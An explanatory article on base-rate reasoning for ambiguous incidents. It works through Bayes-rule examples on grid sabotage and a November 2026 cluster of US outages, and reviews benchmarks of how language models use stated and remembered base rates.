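# Base-rate reasoning when language models explain ambiguous real-world incidents

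## What is a base rate, and how should it enter the explanation of an incident?

Base-rate reasoning means explaining an event by starting from how often each possible cause lies behind events of that kind, and then adjusting for the details of the case. People ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, many questions that call for this kind of reasoning. Suppose the power goes out across a city, and someone asks a chatbot why before the grid operator knows. A storm may have brought down a line, a transformer may have failed, a technician may have opened the wrong switch, or somebody may have cut a cable on purpose. The chatbot can pick one of these causes and present it as the explanation. It can repeat the official account, meaning the explanation that a government, a regulator, an investigating body or the affected company has given so far. It can say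 that nobody knows, which is true but not very helpful. Or it can say roughly how probable each cause is and what new information would change those estimates.

An incident here is a harmful or disruptive event whose cause nobody has yet established, such as an outage, an outbreak or a crash. The cause is deliberate if someone acted to bring the incident about, and mundane if it was an accident, fault, error or natural process without that intent. The base rate of a cause is the proportion of incidents of a given kind that have that cause, estimated before considering the details of the current incident. The past incidents used to calculate it are the reference class.

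Major weather events accounted for about 80 percent of the time American customers spent without electricity in 2024, according to T&D World's *U.S. Power Outages Nearly Double in 2024, Driven by Major Weather Events* (2025). Peterson and Aramayo, of the US Energy Information Administration, attribute Hawaii's frequent interruptions mainly to bad weather, volcanic activity, failures at oil-fired plants and trouble connecting new generators. In Maine and Vermont, the usual cause is storm-damaged trees. None of this gives a figure for sabotage, and the 80 percent measures hours without power, not the number of outages. The 1 in 100 in the following example is therefore an assumption, chosen for easy arithmetic.

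### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability of a cause before one takes a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects the two. It is how many times more probable the evidence is under one cause than under another. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, takes its simplest form in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

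Suppose one outage in a hundred is sabotage, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. A resident reports seeing a van by the substation fence shortly before the lights went out. Suppose such a report is five times as likely after sabotage as after a mundane failure. The posterior odds of sabotage are then 5 to 99, a probability of 5/104, or about 4.8 percent.

Many people find that answer too low, so it helps to redo the sum in whole outages. Of 10,000 outages, 100 are sabotage and 9,900 are not. If half of the sabotage cases and a tenth of the others come with a van report, there are 50 sabotage cases with a report and 990 other cases with one. Only 50 of those 1,040 outages are sabotage, so the report raises the probability of sabotage almost fivefold, but only from 1% to about 4.8%.

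Each further clue multiplies the odds by its own ratio, as long as the clues are independent of one another once the cause is fixed. Three websites carrying the same resident's story count as one clue because they share a source. A second independent clue with a ratio of five would bring the odds to 25 to 99, or 20 percent, and a third to 125 to 99, or 56 percent.

The evidence could also be a dramatic, widely shared video of a blue-white flash above the substation, instead of the van. If failing and sabotaged equipment produce such flashes equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and odds of 1 to 99 do not change. A detail like this is a salient cue, which means it draws attention to an explanation whether or not it is good evidence for it. A flash fits sabotage very well, but its strength as evidence depends on how often a flash would also have appeared if the transformer had simply failed.

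An answer like 4.8 percent should be judged against frequencies over many cases, since any single outage either was sabotage or was not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes degrees of belief as well calibrated when they closely match the corresponding relative frequencies. It traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who considered a man who habitually judges yellow toadstools unwholesome. Ramsey thought that the man's best degree of belief that any one of them is unwholesome is, in general, the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. A chatbot is calibrated if sabotage turns out to be the cause of about one in twenty of the incidents to which it gives a 5 percent chance of sabotage, and if about 70 percent of the claims it makes at 70 percent prove true. A single outage can hardly show whether a chatbot is calibrated. Calibration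 is also not enough, since a chatbot that gave sabotage 1 percent in every outage, whatever the evidence, would be perfectly calibrated under the assumption above but useless. Proper scoring rules, which give the best average score to forecasters who report what they believe, also reward distinguishing outages caused by sabotage from the rest.

### Choosing the reference class

The prior depends on which past incidents one counts, and an incident belongs to many classes at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with its author's chance of living to 80. He is a male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the share of people who reach 80 presumably differs among these groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and frequencies alone do not determine which class to use.

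For outages, the choice of base rate can matter more than the evidence about the particular incident. The United States has had relatively few well-planned attacks on its electricity system, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In Afghanistan, Colombia, Iraq, Peru and Thailand, attackers have regularly targeted power lines and distribution systems. Suppose that during a war one outage in five is sabotage. The prior odds are then 1 to 4, and the same van report raises them to 5 to 4, so the posterior probability is 56 percent instead of 4.8 percent. Two people who give these different answers may agree completely about the van and differ only in the base rate they chose.

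No formula determines the right reference class. A narrower class resembles the present case more closely but contains fewer incidents. The narrowest ("outages in this district this morning") contains only one, so the frequency of sabotage can only be 0 or 1. A workable compromise is to start from a class with enough incidents to estimate a frequency, then treat whatever is special about the case as evidence. A fact used to choose the class should not be counted again as evidence. If the class was chosen because of the war, for example, the war is not a further clue. When two classes are both defensible, it is better to give both base rates, or at least to say which fact the answer depends on.

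The counts behind a base rate can also be unreliable. American utilities report grid emergencies on the Department of Energy's *DOE 417 Form*, which has one box for damage from "actual or suspected intentional human action" and another that covers suspicious activity at a facility. A tally of those boxes can therefore include suspicions that came to nothing and events in which nobody lost power. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, warns that the short deadlines, in some cases about a day, lead to errors and gaps in the reports that can significantly bias statistics based on them. Anyone who quotes a base rate for grid sabotage from such data should say which events were counted.

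### Why people neglect base rates and see intent

People often ignore base rates when they judge what is likely. The classic evidence is Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of Tom W., who was described as orderly, rather dull, fond of science fiction and not fond of other people, and asked them to rank nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. More than 95 percent ranked computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The likelihood rankings correlated at .97 with a third group's rankings of how closely Tom resembled the typical student in each field, and at −.65 with the estimated base rates. The students relied on the sketch even though it came from personality tests that, by their own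 median estimate, would identify the right field only 23 percent of the time.

The Tom W. result is not conclusive, because the students had to supply the base rates themselves. In another experiment Kahneman and Tversky stated them. They told one group that a set of 100 personality descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told a second group the reverse. Both groups then read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the odds on "engineer" should have differed between the groups by a factor of 5.44, whatever the description said. If 50 percent was right for the first group, the second should have answered about 84 percent, but the groups averaged 50 and 55 percent. With no description, people gave the correct 30 and 70 percent. But when they read a description of a man called Dick, written to carry no information about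 his profession, both groups answered 50 percent. Like the flash above the substation, Dick's description had a likelihood ratio of about 1 but still displaced the base rate.

A second habit is judging an explanation more probable because it tells a fuller story. The probability that two things are both true can never exceed the probability that either one is, and judging otherwise is the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told students about a smuggler under police investigation and asked them to rank the likelihood of conclusions the police might reach. For half the students, one conclusion was that he had killed an employee. The other half read that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, and they ranked this as likelier than the first half ranked the killing alone, although it describes only some of the ways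 the killing could have happened. Experts made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of participants, most of them professional analysts, put the chance of a complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations the following year at 0.14 percent. A different group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47 percent. Adding a culprit and a motive makes an explanation of an incident more satisfying, but "foreign agents cut the cable to punish the government" cannot be more probable than "somebody cut the cable".

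People may also be biased towards seeing acts as deliberate. In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) found that people who had to answer quickly were more likely to read ambiguous sentences, such as "He set the house on fire", as describing deliberate acts. Rosset's interpretation is that people assume intent by default and correct themselves with effort. The evidence is mixed, and Brotherton and French (2015), in *Intention Seekers*, note that one attempt to replicate Rosset's studies failed. In one of their own studies, students read an average of 7.5 out of 12 ambiguous sentences as deliberate, and those who did so more often were slightly more inclined to believe conspiracy theories (a correlation of .22). But nobody knows what share of real house fires described this way are deliberate, so 7.5 out of 12 does not by itself show a bias.

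The size of the outcome seems to matter as well. In *A major event has a major cause*, Leman and Cinnirella had 64 people read versions of a story about an attack on a fictional president. Readers endorsed a conspiracy more readily when the president died than when he survived. Andy Vonasch has proposed that conspiracy theories do best when a large event has a small official explanation. According to *728 conspiracy theories*, two experiments with invented events supported this, and disbelief in the official cause accounted for the effect. A blackout across half a country that officials blamed on one faulty relay would fit this pattern.

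Not everyone neglects base rates. Most studies of base-rate neglect used very low base rates and very accurate tests. Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, tried a wider range of problems and fitted a model to each participant separately. They found two clusters of participants, one that ignored the base rate almost entirely and one that took almost full account of it, so an average over both describes hardly any of them.

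People can also give evidence too little weight, which psychologists call conservatism. In *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) had people estimate the share of red chips in a bag before and after seeing some of the chips, and measured separately how much weight each person gave to the prior and to the evidence. Most gave little or no weight to their own prior, though they neglected the prior less when the experimenters supplied it. Many also changed their estimates less than the chips warranted. The two errors showed no apparent systematic relationship within individuals.

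A language model could pick up such habits without anyone intending it. It first learns to predict text, and people write far more about some causes than others. A sabotaged substation gets weeks of articles and coverage of the trial, while a squirrel in a transformer gets at most a paragraph in the local paper. Much of the text also consists of people explaining events, with the leanings described above. Post-training, the later stage that shapes how the model answers people, will favour complete and satisfying stories if the people rating its answers prefer them. It could just as well push the other way, since a developer that penalises conspiracy theories and unfounded accusations may end up with a model that plays down intent even where the evidence for it is good. These possibilities are inferred from how training works, and only experiments can settle which habits a given model has.

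### Two opposite errors

A chatbot can give too much weight to a salient detail, such as the van or the flash, and answer "sabotage" without considering the 99 mundane outages. It can also dismiss real evidence of sabotage because sabotage is rare, and keep answering "probably a technical fault" whatever evidence turns up.

A rare cause can become the most likely explanation if the evidence for it is strong enough. On 3 January 2026, an arson attack severed several high-voltage cables at a canal crossing in south-west Berlin, and 45,000 households lost power. A far-left extremist group claimed the attack online, Euronews (2026) reported, and federal prosecutors opened an investigation on terrorism charges. In the first minutes of the outage, odds of 1 to 99 for sabotage against an accident might have been a sensible starting point. But suppose that signs of arson together with a claim of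 responsibility are a thousand times as common after sabotage as after an accident. The odds of sabotage then become 1,000 to 99, or a probability of about 91 percent.

Dismissing the evidence is probably the harder error to catch. If one outage in a hundred is sabotage, a chatbot that always blames a mundane cause is right 99 times in 100 and would score very well on a test of typical outages. If models resemble the people Howe and colleagues studied, correcting one error may not correct the other. A fair test therefore needs both cases with striking clues whose likelihood ratio is near 1 and cases where strong evidence points to a rare cause.

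## How should base rates have been applied to the outages of November 2026?

In the week of 11 to 17 November 2026, several of the best-known computer systems in the United States failed one after another, and many people asked whether somebody was attacking the country. Explaining a cluster like this requires asking what caused each failure and also whether their closeness in time is evidence of a common cause.

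Microsoft's email service was the first to go down, on Thursday 12 November. The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide. Most of the causes that the organisations gave at the time appear in Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026), Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026) and Hanson's *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (2026). Apple's appears in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

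| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause the organisation gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 Nov | Microsoft | Email and other Microsoft 365 services, for most of a day | A defect from a July update, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 Nov | FAA | Radar and communications at 17 of 22 regional centres | Work to replace copper wire, which flooded old equipment with data |
| 16 Nov | JPMorgan Chase | Online banking, with delays at other large banks | An internal software bug |
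| 16 Nov | United Airlines | Applications for pilots, for 30 minutes | A technology problem |
| 17 Nov | Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |
| 17 Nov | National Security Agency (NSA) | Its classified internal network | Routine maintenance |

Workday, which sells software for managing staff, also had an outage on the 13th. Bank of America and Wells Fargo had trouble that week too. But Chase's bug delayed transactions with other banks, so the three bank outages may be partly one event counted three times.

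### Three hypotheses

Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the outages were unrelated, according to *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had "zero evidence" of any connection. Outages can be connected without an attack, but people who hear only these two positions may think they have to choose between coincidence and attack.

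There are at least three hypotheses. The first is that each organisation had its own fault and the dates coincided by chance. The second is that one attacker or group caused the failures. The third is that the faults were separate but some ordinary factor had made all of them more likely.

The leading candidate for a shared mundane cause is the rush to patch security flaws. AI models have become very good at finding such flaws, and organisations hurry to fix them before attackers with similar models can exploit them. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff on this work and had hired 1,000 contractors to help. Security teams don't always have time to test every update fully, Cliff Steinhauer of the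 National Cybersecurity Alliance said in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026).

Outages can share a mundane cause that is much more direct than rushed patching. In September 2026, a single outage at SpaceXAI affected its chatbot Grok and other companies that relied on its computing power, as Bell (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. When a supplier's system fails, its customers' systems fail at about the same time. Rushed patching would instead produce different faults on different days, which would look a lot like chance from outside.

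### How surprising was the cluster?

Downdetector, a website that collects reports of services not working, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November. That was the highest weekly total in a year, Walker reported, but the past 30 days had brought only three major outages, compared with a typical five. These figures are consistent because the number of reports depends on how many people an outage affects. Microsoft's outage alone left 450 million users without email, so one or two huge outages are enough to produce a record week.

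Suppose that major outages are independent of one another and happen at a steady average of five per 30 days. A week then has 5 × 7/30 of them on average, or about 1.17. For independent events at a constant average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k in a week:

P(k) = e^(−1.17) × 1.17^k / k!

This gives a week a 31 percent chance of no outages, a 36 percent chance of one and a 21 percent chance of two, which leaves about 11 percent for three or more. So even if all three of Downdetector's major outages fell in this one week, unrelated faults would produce a cluster at least that large in about six weeks of the year.

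People asked about this week because of the outages in it, not because they had picked it in advance. The chance that a week chosen beforehand has three or more major outages is 11 percent, but the chance that at least one week in a year does is above 99 percent. Once people were watching, they also counted smaller failures. United's problem affected fewer than 150 flights and might have attracted little notice in a quieter week.

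The cluster and the base rate should be counted by the same rule. Sabin lists seven organisations with outages that week, but the week had at most three major outages by Downdetector's standard, which is the standard used to count the typical five. Putting seven into the same formula would lower the probability to about 1 in 4,700, which would be an astonishing coincidence. To use seven, one would need to know how often failures as brief as United's, or as invisible to the public as the NSA's, happen in ordinary weeks.

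The simple model treats all outages as equal, although this was only the third nationwide ground stop in 25 years. It also assumes a constant rate, whereas outages probably cluster when traffic is heavy or when many organisations install updates at once. And it ignores failures that spread, as Chase's did to other banks. Clustering and spreading would make busy weeks more common than the model's 11 percent, and both can happen without an attacker even though they mean outages aren't independent.

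One can see how little the cluster says about an attack by comparing all three hypotheses. The priors here are assumptions for the sake of the arithmetic. For a given week, let a coordinated attack have a probability of 0.1 percent, rushed patching that has raised the outage rate by half 30 percent, and unrelated faults at the usual rate the remaining 69.9 percent. The probability of three or more outages is then 11 percent at the usual rate and 26 percent at the raised rate. For an attack, call it 100 percent. Multiplying each prior by its figure and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives:

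- unrelated faults: 50 percent
- a shared mundane cause: 49 percent
- a coordinated attack: 0.6 percent

Hawley was right that the cluster makes pure coincidence less likely. But nearly all the probability that coincidence loses goes to the shared mundane cause, which was initially 300 times as likely as an attack. Someone who considered only coincidence and attack, and who used the mistaken 1 in 4,700 figure for coincidence, would start with the same 0.1 percent prior for an attack and end with a probability of 83 percent.

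The 49 percent estimate for the patching hypothesis is too high because it uses the week's count and ignores the month's. If patching had raised the outage rate by half, the month should have had more major outages than usual, but it had three instead of the usual five. Exactly three in 30 days is 3.6 times as probable at the usual rate as at the raised one. The rush of patching may have come in bursts, or the usual five may already include months of it. The counts alone can't settle this, so it is necessary to look at what caused each outage.

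### What investigators found later

The evidence that patches caused the outages is strongest for the NSA and the banks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Forlini that botched patches were linked to both. Three unnamed people told the *Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had privately given members of Congress the same explanation. The fact-checking site Crosscheck examined three claims in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) and judged two unproven and one misleading. It also argued that the official explanations contradict the report. "Contradict" seems too strong for the NSA and Chase, because "routine maintenance" and "a software bug" could both describe a patch that went wrong, though they could also describe many other things.

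The evidence is weaker for Microsoft. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the failure to a hidden Windows defect exposed by a combination of reduced capacity during planned maintenance, Teams traffic that had moved onto the email servers' gateways, and peak North American use. The defect came from an update in July, months before the record batch of fixes in October. IANS's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft* (2026) reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, denied any link to AI or a cyberattack but expected rushed patching to cause disruption for months. But according to Grech's *Six Days in November* (2026), Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had blamed the rush to patch, which is hard to reconcile with Smith's statement.

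No one has shown that the ground stop had anything to do with AI-found flaws. The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December what had happened, as reported in Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Technicians tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. They returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, even though a flaw in the fibre optic line was interfering with the router's configuration. This set off a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network.

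*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports two other accounts. L3Harris, the contractor, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router's maker insists that the device worked as the installer had configured it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that a configuration error and inadequate monitoring had contributed. The accounts differ on who was at fault, but all of them are mundane. A similar failure occurred in 2009, when a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, misconfigured a router and caused an FAA outage that delayed 820 flights.

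That precedent is a better guide than the other nationwide ground stops. Only two came before this one, in September 2001 and January 2023. In 2001, officials grounded flights in response to terrorist hijackings, so that case doesn't show how often an unexplained network failure turns out to be an attack. Counting it as one attack in two ground stops would misleadingly suggest a base rate of 50 percent.

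Each hypothesis covers the whole week, but the truth is probably a mixture. Rushed patching may well have caused both the NSA's outage and the banks', with the ground stop a separate accident. The shared cause could also be broader, such as the strain of changing old systems quickly. But system changes go wrong in ordinary weeks too, so the fact that several outages followed a system change is only weak evidence for a shared cause over chance.

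### The case for suspicion

People had good reasons to be suspicious in mid-November. Senator Rick Scott complained that Americans felt they were not getting the whole story, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted briefings because it was unclear whether "malignant activity" had played a part. The FAA had not yet found the root cause of its failure. The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News the outages were unrelated, then cited an unnamed technical expert who blamed AI. The organisations were also largely investigating themselves. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board has had no members since January 2025, and Hanson found that no federal agency had published an account examining the outages together.

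The threat was also real. On 13 November, the day of the ground stop, the FBI published a warning about ARTEX, an AI framework for testing security that criminals and other attackers were using. According to the summary in Distributed Thinking Systems' *ARTEX and the November Outages* (2026), the FBI had seen campaigns using ARTEX since at least August, and some intruders had gained privileged access to a network in less than three hours. Microsoft had also reported on 6 November that a criminal group was using ARTEX against financial organisations.

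This is a good reason to raise the prior for an attack, especially on a bank. Raising the prior in the calculation above tenfold, to 1 percent, raises the posterior from 0.6 percent to about 6 percent. The date of the warning adds very little further evidence, because the campaigns had been going on for months and the FBI would presumably have published its warning around then whether or not anything else had failed.

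Grech objects that "coincidence" is not an explanation but "a decision not to look", which is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the word to end a conversation. But the hypothesis of unrelated faults can be checked, because it implies that each organisation has its own fault to find. The FAA kept looking after officials had said there was no sign of an attack, and found the bad fibre line. An investigator who puts the probability of an attack at 1 percent should still search the logs for intruders, because the effort is small compared with the harm a missed intruder could do.

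Grech also objects that the FAA denied any link to AI before it knew the root cause, but goes too far in arguing that nobody can rule something out before knowing what happened. A doctor can rule out a broken bone with an X-ray and still not know why the leg hurts. Whether a cause can be ruled out depends on how good the check was, which is a separate question from how much weight an official denial deserves.

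Several findings would have made an attack considerably more likely. The clearest would have been the same malicious code or stolen credentials in the networks of two of the organisations, which would be very unlikely if the faults were separate. Others would have been a claim of responsibility with details that only the attacker could know, or a failure that continued after engineers had undone the change they blamed for it.

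In the FAA's case, the evidence instead pointed to a fault. The network stabilised after L3Harris blocked traffic from two sites, and by 17 November investigators had recreated the El Dorado failure, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. The underlying cause was still unclear then, but a failure that engineers can reproduce themselves is much more likely to be a fault than an attack.

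### Why a thousand posts can count as one

The most popular theory online was that the outages must be connected. PeakMetrics, a firm that monitors social media, analysed posts about six of the outages and gave its results to Sabin. Suspected bots wrote roughly 30 percent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories. The share was 26 percent for Microsoft's outage, 31 percent for Bank of America's and 34 percent for Workday's. Suspected bots also wrote 28 percent of the posts linking Chase's outage to other disruptions.

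For Workday, bots also wrote 27 percent of the posts that weren't conspiratorial, so they were only somewhat more common among the conspiratorial ones. PeakMetrics used software to decide which accounts were bots and which posts were conspiratorial, and some of those decisions will be wrong. If its figures are roughly right, people wrote about 70 percent of the conspiratorial posts.

Bots can make one claim look like many. During Microsoft's outage, suspected bots circulated identical posts linking it to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive and to bank outages in Japan and Paraguay. Suppose that a post blaming hackers is twice as likely to appear after an attack as after a fault. Posts from ten people who reached that conclusion independently would multiply the odds of an attack by 2^10, or 1,024, and raise a prior of 0.1 percent to 51 percent. Ten copies of one post would only double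 the odds, raising the same prior to 0.2 percent. If the people running the bots would have spread the claim whatever the cause, the posts should not change the odds at all.

Reputable sources can also repeat a single report. Stanciuc, Forlini and Grech all repeat the *Washington Sun*'s report about the banks and the NSA, which rests on the same three unnamed people, so a reader who finds it in all four places still has only one report. A chatbot that searches the web can mistake repetition for independent evidence in either direction, by taking copied posts as evidence of an attack or by taking many articles about one official's denial as separate confirmations that there was none.

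On the evening of 17 November, a well-calibrated chatbot could have put the probability of a coordinated attack at a few percent at most, named separate faults as the most likely explanation, and added that rushed patching might connect some of them. It should also have mentioned that the FAA was still looking for its root cause. There appears to be no published record of what chatbots told people about these outages. *Newsweek* disclosed that its staff used an AI assistant, Martyn, to produce Hanson's article on the ground stop, but that doesn't show how a model answers when someone asks it for the cause.

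The closest evidence comes from *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026), which describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse. However, the testers already knew these stories were false, whereas nobody had the full answer in the first days of the November outages.

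## Do models use base rates, whether stated or not?

A language model needs three abilities to use base rates when explaining an outage, and it can have one without the others. If a user mentions that one outage in a hundred is sabotage, the model has to use that figure. Most users give no figure, so the model has to supply one from what it learned in training. When a resident reports a van by the substation fence, the model has to adjust its estimate by the right amount. Researchers have tested all three abilities, but with exams, coins, film ratings and hospital staff, so the results should be applied to incidents with some care.

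### Rates in the prompt

Models have little trouble repeating a rate. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) put 15 control questions to 16 models from eight developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini Pro 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Some questions stated the probability, for example that a graduate programme admits 25 percent of applicants. Others required a simple calculation, such as the chance of drawing a heart. The models returned the right figures, with no bias in either direction.

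This is an easy test, because the questions contained no evidence to combine with the rate. Kahneman and Tversky's participants also used the stated rates correctly until they were given a description. A harder test would state the rate and add a vivid detail with a likelihood ratio of 1, such as the flash above the substation.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that when models were told a coin's bias and also shown flips, the flips outweighed the stated bias. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much the models should have trusted what they were told. In poker, players can calculate how common each hand is from the cards in the deck. But *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* (Ilanyan and Jain) found severe base-rate neglect across 1,084 estimates by Llama-3.1-70B. The model also made too little use of the opponent's actions,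 so it made both of the errors that Howe and colleagues found in people.

### Rates from memory

The main part of OptimismBench gives no rates. It has 60 short scenarios about exams, small businesses, exercise habits and similar matters, and Cho and Koshiyama asked each model about each scenario in two separate prompts. One prompt asked for the probability of the good outcome, such as a student passing an exam, and the other for the probability of the bad one. The two answers should add up to 100. The score, called Skew, is

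Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

averaged over the scenarios. In one case GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72 percent chance of passing and a 20 percent chance of failing, for a Skew of 72 − 80 = −8.

By this measure, all 16 models were biased. Cho and Koshiyama call 14 of them optimistic, with scores from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash), and the other two pessimistic, with scores of −5.1 (Claude Opus 4.6) and −7.7 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The scores depended much more on the model than on the language the researchers used.

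The labels are misleading, though. The formula is the same as P(good) + P(bad) − 100, so swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged. A model that gave every new shop a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of failure would score 0, although it would be wildly optimistic. The average answers of six models, from a pilot with five runs per question, show how little the score has to do with optimism:

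| Model | P(good) | P(bad) | Skew | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | Optimistic |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | Optimistic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | Optimistic |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | Optimistic |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | Optimistic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | Pessimistic |

Three of the five "optimistic" models rated bad outcomes as more likely than good ones. Cho and Koshiyama describe GPT-5.4-mini's result as inflation of both answers. OptimismBench does establish that, when nobody supplies a rate, a model's estimate depends on whether the question asks about an outcome or its opposite. A chatbot might put the chance that an outage was sabotage at 30 percent and then, in a new conversation, put the chance that it was something else at 80 percent. Asking for all the possible causes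 at once, with probabilities that add up to 100 percent, removes this inconsistency, although the probabilities can still be wrong.

Post-training changes the score in different directions for different families of models. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after post-training. The score fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen models and rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama models. It rose by 53.5 points in a small Gemma model and fell by 2.8 in a Mistral model, though the researchers could read only about a tenth of the Mistral model's answers from before post-training. The changes were not a consistent improvement, since the score moved closer to zero in five of the eleven models and further from it in six.

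Testing whether a remembered rate is correct requires questions with known answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, built such a test from American life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. They gave 11 models a person's sex and an age the person had reached, then asked for a guess at the age at death and the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Someone who knew the tables perfectly would have been right 56.8 percent of the time.

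Five of the 11 models (Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3) were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Their guesses were right 54.2 percent of the time, and their average confidence was 53.5 percent. The six chat models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, were right 52.8 percent of the time, but their average confidence was 66.5 percent.

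Models can recall a base rate very well when it comes from a widely published table. The causes of outages are harder because no comparable table exists for grid sabotage. Nobody seems to have checked what share of outages a model attributes to each cause when given no other details about the incident.

### How far new evidence moves an estimate

Adding a single sentence to a scenario can shift a model's estimate. Cho and Koshiyama tested this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, adding, for instance, that a student had got several practice questions right. Favourable sentences raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and unfavourable ones lowered them by 7 to 10.

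These shifts are not necessarily errors, because the added sentences were real evidence. Starting from 50 percent, a rise of 14 points corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, which seems reasonable for a few correct practice answers. But the same rise would take much stronger evidence for a rare cause, since going from 1 percent to 15 percent requires a likelihood ratio of about 17. OptimismBench can't show whether models raise the probability of rare causes too much on modest evidence, because sensible estimates in its scenarios lie between 20 and 80 percent.

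Estimates also often moved the wrong way, which is more worrying. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models series of four scenarios in which the evidence became progressively stronger. In English, 28 to 33 percent of the comparisons showed a reversal, where stronger evidence for an outcome led to a lower estimate or stronger evidence against it led to a higher one. The rate reached 47 percent in other languages, and random answers would produce about half. Some reversals may be small, since a model's answers vary a little from run to run. The same models committed the conjunction fallacy in only 0 to 10 percent of cases in English. A chatbot might therefore avoid the mistake that people made about the smuggler but still lower its estimate of sabotage when told about a second cut cable.

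Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, followed estimates through whole conversations. They tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The simplest task was to watch 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and predict the next. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability of heads after t flips with h heads as

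P(heads) = (h + 1) / (t + 2)

After seven heads in ten flips, that is 8/12, or 67 percent. The models usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller ones often stayed too close to 50 percent, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100.

In a second task, the models received 50 film ratings by an unknown viewer, with the titles hidden. They had to identify which of four types the viewer was and predict the viewer's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured how much probability would have to move between the possible answers to match the Bayesian result. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, this distance fell from 61 to 45 percent for the type of viewer, but rose from 28 to 53 percent for the rating. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models had only each type's average rating for a film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full spread.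 Still, a model could similarly become better at recognising signs of sabotage without giving better probabilities for the cause.

Medical triage is the BayesBench task most like explaining an incident, since the evidence comes from one person's account. A simulated patient described symptoms bit by bit and might exaggerate or understate them. The strongest models eventually gave about 80 percent probability to the patient's true reporting style, but they did not reliably correct for it when judging how urgent the case was. Even when patients reported accurately, the models misjudged between 54 and 95 percent of the cases labelled "urgent", often by calling them emergencies. A chatbot with the same weakness could notice that a witness to an outage was exaggerating and still take the account at face value.

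### Wrong inputs or wrong arithmetic?

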